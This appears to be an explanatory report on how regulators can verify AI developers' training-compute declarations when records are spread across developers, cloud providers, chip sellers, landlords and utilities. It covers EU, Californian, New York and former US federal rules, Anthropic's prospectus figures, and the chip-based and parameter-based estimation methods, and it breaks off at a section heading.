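# Verifying AI compute declarations when many bodies hold the records

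## What a compute declaration is and who holds the records behind it

A compute declaration is a statement to an authority or the public about how much computing power an AI developer used, what the developer used it for, or whether the amount crossed a legal threshold. Verifying one requires comparing it with the underlying logs, bills, sales records, meter readings and accounts. The developer keeps some of these. The rest are with the companies that rent out the computers, sell the chips, own the buildings and supply the electricity, often in several countries.

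### Counting computing power

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. AI developers run them on specialised chips: graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. Every chip has a theoretical peak rate, but real work reaches only part of it because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The fraction reached is called utilisation. A chip-hour is one chip available or in use for one hour.

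Training is the stage in which a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and the applicable rule defines which operations count.

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which own or lease data centres and sell access to them. For example, Anthropic said in October 2025 that it would train its Claude models on up to one million TPUs, chips that Google rents out through its cloud business, according to CNA's *Anthropic to use Google's AI chips worth tens of billions*.

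Regulators count compute because it is one of the few things they can know about a model early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for using it. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts. Outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design. It also tracks cost, so duties tied to it fall on the companies with the most money. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that large-scale training needs big clusters of chips, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

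Regulators use training compute as a proxy for a model's capability, so they set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties begin. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023 used 10^26. Erben and colleagues concede that the proxy has weakened. Developers now gain capability from work after the main training run and from longer computation when a model is used, and better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. Erben and colleagues still regard compute as the best measure available before a model is released.

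### Three kinds of declaration

A model total is a figure for the training compute of a single model, such as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Checking it requires records of every training stage that the rule counts, wherever the developer ran it.

A threshold statement reports only whether a model has crossed a compute threshold or will cross it. It reveals less than the model's total compute and is often easier to check, since a developer at five times the threshold can misestimate its compute by a factor of two and still answer correctly. Near the threshold, even a small error can change the answer, so the checker needs nearly everything required to verify the total.

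A company breakdown divides all the compute that a company used over some period among training, research, serving customers and other uses. It covers a set of chips, whatever models ran on them, so the checker also needs to know about failed experiments and idle machines. Even a correct breakdown might not let anyone work out the training compute of any one model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts both the amount of compute and its allocation between training and inference among the properties that parties can verify now or in the near future.

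### The record holders

Six kinds of record holder matter most. Public authorities also receive copies of some of these records.

| Record holder | What its records contain | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training logs, model size, amount of data, which team used which chips and for what | Any outside confirmation; the developer is the party under examination |
| Cloud provider | Number and type of chips rented, hours, network set-up, data traffic, bills | The customer's work with other providers; often the exact purpose of the work |
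| Chip seller | Type, number and date of chips sold, and the buyer | Who rents the chips afterwards, where they end up, whether they run at all |
| Data-centre landlord | The tenant, the space, the power capacity under contract | The work done inside, and often the number of chips |
| Utility | Electricity delivered to a site over time | Chip types, the division among tenants, the purpose of the work |
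| Financial auditor | Whether spending on compute agrees with contracts and invoices | Operations and chip-hours; the audit is in money |

Only the developer's records show what the chips were used for and for which model. Other records can each corroborate part of this. The cloud provider's records corroborate the most, because it already collects detailed data for billing and monitoring performance. If one customer rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks, that is evidence of a large training run, as Erben and colleagues point out. The same data give only an upper limit on the run's size, since the customer may have used some of the chips for something else.

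*AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes Project Rainier, an Amazon installation with a million Trainium 2 chips for Anthropic. It spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, according to a person familiar with the project. Most of the chips handle inference, but Anthropic switches some of them to training in the evening and pauses those runs during the day when customer demand rises. A monthly electricity bill for one of the sites would combine the two uses, as would a rental contract for all the chips. To separate them, a checker would need hourly records and a way to tell training from inference.

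The same company may also be both the developer and the cloud provider, as Google is, in which case the provider's bill does not come from an independent party.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, and Anthropic's gives a rare view of one developer's compute. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. The commission declared the registration effective on 18 November, the day Anthropic priced the shares (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic wrote the prospectus for investors, so it gives compute quantities in dollars.

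The suppliers in the October version, with the amounts that Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* took from it, were these:

| Supplier | Role | Chips | Spending over the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leases equipment | Google TPUs | About $161.2 billion |
| SpaceXAI | Rents out capacity | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Google | Cloud provider | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion |
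| Amazon | Cloud provider | Trainium among others | At least $110 billion |
| Microsoft | Cloud provider | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion |
| Nscale | Rents out capacity | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion |
| Lambda | Rents out capacity | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion |
| AMD | Sells hardware | AMD GPUs | Expected to exceed $20 billion |

Anthropic expected a further $125–150 billion of TPU capacity from Google and other providers between 2028 and 2031. All these sums are for future capacity, some of it cancellable, and provide little information about operations already performed.

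Landlords and utilities would also hold records under Anthropic's plan for dedicated data centres, which Forlini (2026) reported from the filing in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Outside partners would provide the property and power and run the sites day to day, while Anthropic leased the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. The more Anthropic builds this way, the fewer of its records the big cloud providers will hold.

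The October filing only partly shows how Anthropic divides its compute between research and customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, at most 27% of the total. Tom's Hardware subtracted that amount and up to $640 million for free access to Claude, and estimated that at least $5.93 billion, or about 66%, went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split, the share of each chip type or the capacity in gigawatts.

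So the filing comes close to giving a breakdown of the company's compute, but it is almost no help in finding the total for a single model. The research share combines the training of released models, unsuccessful experiments and the staff's own use of Claude. Shares of spending can also differ from shares of operations. Anthropic states that capacity bought at short notice typically costs more per unit, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported $5 billion of such purchases from the amended filing. If most of that capacity went to customers, their share of spending would overstate their share of operations.

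Even the total of future commitments depends on the date and on what is included. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that a confidential draft Reuters saw in September put planned spending with six partners at $518 billion or more. The October version left the table of contractual obligations blank, but Tom's Hardware added up the deals it named and got $782–807 billion. The 2 November amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that this excludes another $150–175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without a fixed dollar commitment.

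Other companies' documents contain some of what is missing from the prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 filings in the US securities database that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them by Anthropic itself. The prospectus of one supplier, SpaceX, quoted by Willison (2026) in May, put Anthropic's payments at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. By October the figure in Anthropic's own filing was about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The two companies had signed further agreements in between, so both documents could be correct, but a checker who overlooked the dates would have mistaken the change for a discrepancy.

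Capacity figures also appear piecemeal. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) gives roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts for Colossus 1, the first SpaceXAI site that Anthropic rented. When Anthropic announced an agreement with Amazon, it said it expected nearly one gigawatt by the end of the year. Outsiders can use such figures to estimate the size of a company's chip fleet. The research organisation Epoch AI converted the total power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, but was less certain about Anthropic. These estimates cover how much computing the chips could do and don't show how anyone used them.

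Suppliers are also not fully independent of the developers they bill. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors, and Anthropic lists this combination among the risks to its business. Their bills are still another party's records, but that party has a stake in the result.

### Accuracy and completeness

The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification in general as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. It holds that developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside checks. Erben and colleagues describe two ways a developer could break the rules, and verifying compute declarations means checking for both. The developer may under-report the compute used for a model to stay below a threshold, or it may not declare a large training run at all.

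Under-reporting makes a declaration inaccurate, and a checker can look for it by comparing the declared number with records that should agree with it. Non-declaration leaves out something the developer should have declared, so the record is incomplete. The checker then has no number to compare and has to start with the chips, the customers or the buildings and find out what each was doing.

A declaration can be accurate but incomplete. Suppose a developer declares nine training runs and all nine figures match the bills, but there was a tenth run. Further checks on the nine would not reveal it. A developer can also list every run but miscount the compute used in one of them.

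### An invented example: one model in three jurisdictions

The following case is invented. A developer trains one model for 60 days on 50,000 rented chips: 20,000 in jurisdiction A, 15,000 in B and 15,000 in C, with a different cloud provider in each. Every chip has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40% utilisation. Sixty days are 5,184,000 seconds, so the part in A comes to

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

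| Jurisdiction | Chips | Chip-hours | Training compute at 40% utilisation | Upper limit at the full peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 28.8 million | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP |
| B | 15,000 | 21.6 million | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| C | 15,000 | 21.6 million | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Whole run | 50,000 | 72 million | 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |

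(The parts add up to slightly less than the whole because of rounding.)

The scale is modest for 2026, since Colossus 1 alone has more than four times as many chips. The peak rate is also realistic. An Amazon engineer told Albergotti that Rainier could reach 1,300 exaflops (1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s), which is 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip when divided among a million chips.

The whole run exceeds a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but none of its three parts does. Each cloud provider can report its own part correctly, and each jurisdiction can find that part below the threshold. If the developer declares 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP as the work done in A, the figure is accurate but the declaration is incomplete. If it declares the same figure as the model's total, the figure itself is also wrong, even though it matches every record in A.

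Utilisation matters as much as the split. The provider in A knows from its bills that it rented out 20,000 chips for 60 days. If it doesn't know how heavily they were used, it can calculate only an upper limit of 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which is what 20,000 chips would perform at full rate or 50,000 at 40%. An authority in A that relied on the bills alone would therefore suspect that the part in its territory had crossed the threshold, when that part had reached only about two-fifths of the threshold.

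## Which public bodies receive compute information, and what each can demand

The authority in the invented case had only rental bills, so it could only put an upper limit on the work done in its territory. Whether it could obtain anything better would depend on its legal powers. Under the US state laws, training compute determines which developers have duties concerning risk assessments, safety incidents and published policies, but developers do not have to report a compute figure. The EU comes closer to collecting that figure. The US federal government once went further than either under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

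| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who supplies the information, and to whom | What it covers about compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notice | In force | Developer, to the European Commission | Evidence that a model has met the threshold condition or will meet it |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | In force | Developer, to the AI Office or national authorities when they ask | The training process, among other things |
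| EU AI Act, information request | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 | Developer, to the Commission | Anything necessary to assess compliance |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | No figure; training above 10^26 operations brings a developer under the Act |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Compute helps decide which developers have duties |
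| Executive Order 14110, models | Revoked | Developer, to the Department of Commerce | Training activities for models above 10^26 operations |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Revoked | Owner of the cluster, to the Department of Commerce | Location and total computing power of each large cluster |
| Executive Order 14110, cloud customers | Revoked | Cloud provider, to the Department of Commerce | Large training runs by foreign customers |

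Every duty in the table that is still law, or soon will be, falls on developers. Only the revoked order also sought information from cloud providers and the owners of computing clusters.

### The European Union

The AI Act puts its duties on a model's "provider", meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, not the cloud provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models in capability, so it treats that model as one with systemic risk.

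*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. The notice must include the information necessary to demonstrate that the model meets or will meet the condition. In the terms used earlier, the notice is a threshold statement with evidence attached. A developer far above 10^25 FLOP could demonstrate this with a conservative lower estimate of its compute, without giving the exact total.

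It is less clear when a developer "knows" that a model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues reason that companies spending so much on compute must plan it in detail, and they propose that developers give notice when they commit resources to the main training run. Earlier notice gives the regulator more time but a less certain figure. Some developers may also move to continuous training, in which compute builds up gradually with no single moment of commitment. An early notice can contain only planned compute, so verifying the amount used requires a second figure after training ends.

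That figure would have to come from the developer's technical documentation. Article 53 requires the developer to keep this documentation up to date and to include the model's training process, its test results and the items listed in Annex XI to the Act. The developer hands it over only when a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. The Commission may also adopt rules on how developers measure and calculate two of the Annex XI items, to make the documentation "comparable and verifiable".

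Openly licensed models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they carry systemic risk. If the developer of an open model puts its training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, that claim exempts the developer from drawing up the documentation that would support it. To check the claim, the Commission would have to use its wider power to request information.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the developer's documentation "or any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance, which could include training logs and cloud bills. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

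Under the article, the Commission can send the request only to the developer or its representative, so it cannot demand the cloud provider's own copy of a bill. It can ask for the copy the developer received, but that copy comes from the company under examination.

If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out the details. Evaluators may receive access to the source code, the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access may match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators looked at.

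This access is better suited to testing what a model can do than to checking how much compute went into it. The weights show the model's size, which is one input to a compute estimate, but not how much data the developer used or how often it repeated a training stage. The computers that host a finished model may also be in a different building from those that trained it, or belong to a different company.

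The Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. But the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its powers where those fall short, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Dialogues are quicker, but formal requests carry the warning about fines in Article 91. A figure a developer gives in answer to a formal request is therefore more useful for verification than the same figure mentioned in a meeting.

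The number of models may limit how many figures the AI Office can examine closely. Erben and colleagues projected that 25 to 2,007 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026. A small staff could go through each developer's evidence for 25 models, but with 2,007 it could do little more than register the notices. Old cases may add to the work, because the Commission has five years from an offence to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. A cloud provider may have deleted its hourly usage data long before then.

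### Who else may see the EU's records

National authorities in the EU can request a developer's documentation, but under Article 88 of the *EU AI Act*, only the Commission can enforce the developer's duties. A national market surveillance authority that needs help must ask the Commission to use its powers. This puts most of the EU's evidence about any one model with the Commission.

Article 53 makes all information obtained under it, including trade secrets, subject to the Act's confidentiality rules in Article 78, so any onward transfer must comply with them. The public sees much less of this information. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk without exposing trade secrets, but Article 52 does not require the list to include compute figures.

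The implementing regulation is more specific about cases that may end in a fine. The Commission may not disclose business secrets from the file, with exceptions for the developer's right to defend itself. The developer receives redacted copies of the documents cited against it. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full versions, on condition that they do not share them with the developer.

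These rules matter to cloud providers because the regulation lets people and companies supply documents voluntarily. The Commission lacks the power to demand a cloud provider's bills and usage records, but the provider could choose to send them. By doing so, it would agree that the Commission may give the developer's side access under the rules just described. The provider would be giving evidence against a customer, possibly one worth tens of billions of dollars, and the customer would probably find out. Providers are therefore most likely to volunteer records that support what the developer has declared.

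### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later modifications. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Covered developers must also report serious safety incidents to the Office, normally within 15 days.

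None of these documents has to contain a compute figure. Each developer uses the 10^26 threshold to decide for itself whether the requirements apply. A company that concludes it is below the threshold sends no notice or calculation, so the Office cannot tell from its own files whether the company was right, miscounted or stayed silent on purpose. The EU has a similar problem with models that nobody notifies, but the Commission can designate such a model once it becomes aware of it, and its scientific panel can alert the Commission.

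The Office has no general power under SB 53 to demand training logs or cloud bills. The attorney general enforces the Act and could seek such records in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect the company. The Act does help by requiring a developer that removes trade secrets or other sensitive details from its published documents to keep the full version for five years, though this duty does not extend to the cloud provider.

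SB 53 lets the Office send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other appropriate state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. The Office is not required to share them, and because the reports concern incidents, an agency that received one might learn nothing about the size of the training run.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with Scott Singer and eleven others for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the idea behind the law. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies gain the means to verify their claims. The report lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make well in early implementation. For compute, the design's "trust" half is complete, but it mostly lacks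 the means to verify, since no public body receives the number on which coverage depends.

New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois, with SB 315, have followed with similar frameworks, according to Ziosi. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than California does, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer may therefore send several states separate filings about the same models. Comparing these filings could expose contradictions about risks or incidents, but it cannot expose discrepancies in compute figures that the state offices never received.

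California and EU authorities could still compare which developers consider themselves covered. California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so if a developer publishes a framework in California because of a model it also sells in the EU, it should normally have notified the Commission, and the model should be on the Commission's list. Anyone could make this comparison from public documents. A mismatch would give the Commission grounds for an Article 91 request, but it would not prove a breach. The developer may never have released the model in the EU, or may have persuaded the Commission under Article 52 that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute.

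### The federal government

Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require reports to the Department of Commerce. Companies developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to describe their training activities and security measures, state who held the model's weights, and report its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

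The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data centre, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. These reports would have given the Department a capacity figure that did not depend on what developers said about their models.

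The order directed the Department to write a regulation requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models that could assist cyberattacks. The Department proposed that regulation in January 2024, and in September it proposed another requiring quarterly reports on models and clusters. It had finished neither regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order is evidence that a government can design a system with several independent sources, but there is no record of how well one works.

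The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was still a bill in December 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and it would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would preserve state laws if they protect the public more than the federal law does. She had not released the full text by the end of November.

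*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If the outlined version became law, developers would have a federal regime in addition to the stricter state ones, with more parallel filings.

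The Department of Commerce still receives one kind of compute record because it controls chip exports. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released on 19 November show that, as of 11 May, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then, Lau and colleagues report. A checker who counted the licensed chips as installed would have credited those buyers with computing power they had not received. The release also shows that a legislature can pass company records held by one public body to others, on a timetable that no regulator controls.

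An export licence names the buyer of the chips, but the buyer can rent them to someone else. On 16 November the Department issued an interim rule against one form of this, in which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in data centres outside China. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. This could produce useful location records, but they would belong to companies, and an authority would need a legal way to obtain them.

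### When the records are abroad

A developer that sells a model in the EU has the same duties wherever it trained the model, but evidence of training done outside the EU is harder to obtain. To check a figure for a model trained at Project Rainier, Amazon's installation for Anthropic in the US state of Indiana, the Commission would write to Anthropic, which would answer with its own logs and its copies of Amazon's bills. Amazon holds the original records of which chips ran and when, but Article 91 does not apply to it in its role as a cloud provider. California receives Anthropic's risk summaries, but the chips are outside that state too. Data centres inside the EU report their energy use under a separate law, which does not cover the Indiana site.

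To make this easier, Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on estimates based on hardware, like the calculation for the invented run. An outsider could check a rough estimate of this kind using public information and "cooperation from compute providers". The researchers also advise against demanding every chip's log. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and a full set of logs would be unmanageable. They would instead accept averages for the number of chips, utilisation and total time.

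Averages are less sensitive and easier to send across a border, but they are also easier to get wrong because the receiving authority cannot see how the developer calculated them. If the Commission cannot require the cloud provider to cooperate, it must either accept the developer's averages or persuade the developer to authorise direct confirmation from the provider. It could ask for this authorisation as part of an Article 91 request. If the developer refused, the Commission would have to argue that the confirmation was "necessary" to assess compliance, and the article does not specify the limits of that term.

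### The invented run under these rules

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model, which took 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP over 60 days in three jurisdictions, sells it in the EU and has more than $500 million in revenue.

The EU threshold is easy to check. The run performs about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day and passes the threshold of 10^25 on the sixth day. Even if the developer had failed to foresee this, its notice would be due around the twentieth day, with about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP done and two-thirds of the run still to come. The bills from A would almost be enough to show that the run passed the threshold. The chips there could have performed 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP at their full rate, so they passed it on their own if their utilisation was above 10%, and a developer is unlikely to pay for 60 days at a lower rate than that. The Commission can confirm that the model is covered without B or C, though it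 needs both to confirm the total.

The position under California's law is much weaker. The model is only 4% above the 10^26 threshold, and without the part in C the total is 7.3 × 10^25. Even all three sets of bills would not settle whether the run exceeds the threshold without a reliable figure for utilisation, because it would fall below if average utilisation were 38% instead of 40%. A developer could present either figure in good faith. In any case, the Office of Emergency Services would not receive the calculation and would have no power of its own to ask the three cloud providers for their records.

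Under Executive Order 14110, the Department would have received only the developer's own declaration, because dividing the run among three sites would have avoided both of the outside reports. The developer would have had to report the model, as its total exceeded 10^26 operations. But a cluster became reportable only at a peak of 10^20 operations per second, which would have required 100,000 of these chips in a single data centre. The chips in A have a combined peak of 2 × 10^19, and those in B and C have less. The duty on cloud providers would not have applied either, even for a foreign developer, because until the Department set other criteria, the order counted only models trained on a cluster of that size.

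## Why the same training run is reported with different numbers

The hypothetical run in A, B and C is so close to California's threshold that a small error in utilisation would move it across. People who agree on every measurement can still report different totals if one includes the computation used to prepare the training data and another leaves it out. A developer may also knowingly report too low a number.

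Differences of definition, measurement error and misreporting need different remedies, but they look the same from outside because each produces two numbers that do not match. A difference of definition disappears once both sides explain what they counted and one of them recalculates. Better records reduce measurement error but do not eliminate it. Only misreporting involves fault, and an authority must rule out a different definition and an honest error before it can establish misreporting.

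A common standard removes only part of the disagreement over definitions. The most detailed official attempt at one is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. It also considers it impossible to list everything that counts as training compute, because training methods vary widely and change quickly, so developers have to apply a general rule to unforeseen cases. The Commission has also revised its own definitions. Its draft proposed 10^22 FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, but the final text uses 10^23. Authorities outside the EU can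 choose other definitions.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method starts with what the chips could have done and scales it down to what they did:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. This formula gave 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP for the invented run at 40% utilisation.

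Bills can support N and L, but not U. Language-model training typically reaches between 20% and 60% of the peak rate, according to Erben and colleagues, so the same bill is compatible with totals that differ by a factor of three. At 35% of the peak rate, the invented run comes to 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below 10^26.

One of the European Commission's worked examples is just as sensitive to the assumed utilisation. An image model took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumes a peak rate of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, and obtains about 10^23 FLOP (1.08 × 10^23 before rounding). At 45% utilisation, the total would be 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 line for general-purpose models.

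The peak rate can also cause errors, because it depends on the number format. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or coarser 8-bit ones, and halving the bits roughly doubles the rate, so reading the wrong line of the data sheet puts the result out by a factor of about two. The Commission, like Erben and colleagues, counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its format, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training at the same utilisation reaches a threshold in about half the time. Some chips run two jobs in different formats at once, and current tools cannot measure the utilisation of each. In such cases, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

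To add hours on different chips, one must first convert them, normally by the ratio of the chips' peak rates in the number formats used. The Commission's examples list the A100 at 300 trillion FLOP/s and the newer H100 at 989 trillion, so one H100-hour equals about 3.3 A100-hours. If the H100 ran in 8-bit format, the ratio would be about 6.6.

For a mixed cluster, the European Commission uses an average peak rate weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works if all types run for the same time at the same utilisation. Suppose 10,000 older chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s run at 50% utilisation, while 10,000 newer ones with twice that peak run at 30%. The average peak is 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s and the average utilisation is 40%, which gives 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s for the cluster. Calculating each type separately gives 5 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^18, or 1.1 × 10^19 together. Even with correct inputs,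 the averages overstate the total by 9%.

### Counting from the model

The parameter method counts the arithmetic that the model requires, regardless of the chips used. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

For each token, training makes a forward pass through the model and then a backward pass. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies an incoming value and the model adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter. The backward pass works out how to correct the model's error, and it needs two such multiplications and additions: one carries the error back to the preceding layer, and the other calculates the correction for the parameter itself. That makes four more operations, six in all, and so

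C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If the invented model has 10^12 parameters and trained on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, the estimate is 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP.

D counts every token processed, including repeats. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters that made 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens. Its D is therefore about 10 trillion, and its training compute about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the dataset's size for D would make the compute estimate 164 times too small.

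The formula assumes a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter once. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, so P should count only those. If a quarter of the 10^12 parameters were active for each token, the estimate would fall to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Image models that apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture need more operations than the formula gives. Parameters that the developer keeps fixed during a training stage need four operations per token instead of six.

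Long texts also require more computation, because language models compare tokens with one another. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did about 5% of its training on texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues report that the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this model, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The Commission tries to exclude cases where text length matters by limiting the formula to models with far more parameters than one-twelfth the number of input tokens. This limit excludes almost nothing, since a model with a billion parameters would fail the test only at inputs of about 12 billion tokens.

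An experimental design called BitNet replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could then fall to about 0.16, which would reduce the invented model's total to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. But they derive 0.16 from the energy the operations use, not from the number of operations. If a developer used 0.16 and an authority insisted on 6, their totals would differ by a factor of 38.

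### How far apart honest estimates can be

The two estimates for the invented run differ by only 2%, but its numbers were chosen to be tidy. Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 real models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They propose that developers report both estimates, partly because a wide gap may reveal an omission. They also propose that the regulator use an average of the two.

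The study's main text averages two estimates using the geometric mean (the square root of their product), but its annex uses the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. For example, estimates of 8.5 × 10^25 and 1.19 × 10^26, which are a typical distance apart, have a geometric mean of 1.006 × 10^26 and a harmonic mean of 9.92 × 10^25. Two authorities that followed different parts of the study would therefore put this model on opposite sides of a 10^26 threshold.

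The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, and expects them to document their assumptions and uncertainties. If the true total is 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, any report between 8.0 × 10^25 and 1.49 × 10^26 meets that condition, so the highest acceptable figure is almost 1.9 times the lowest. A developer could also report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, when the true amount was as high as 1.04 × 10^25.

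The 30% margin exists because a developer may have to estimate compute before training is complete. The Commission wants developers to make a first estimate before the main run starts, and to keep monitoring their compute use if that estimate is below the threshold. If a notice is due, it should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer arrived at it. The wording of Article 52 does not require this much detail. An estimate with a 30% margin is also not precise enough to support the second significant figure.

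### What counts as training

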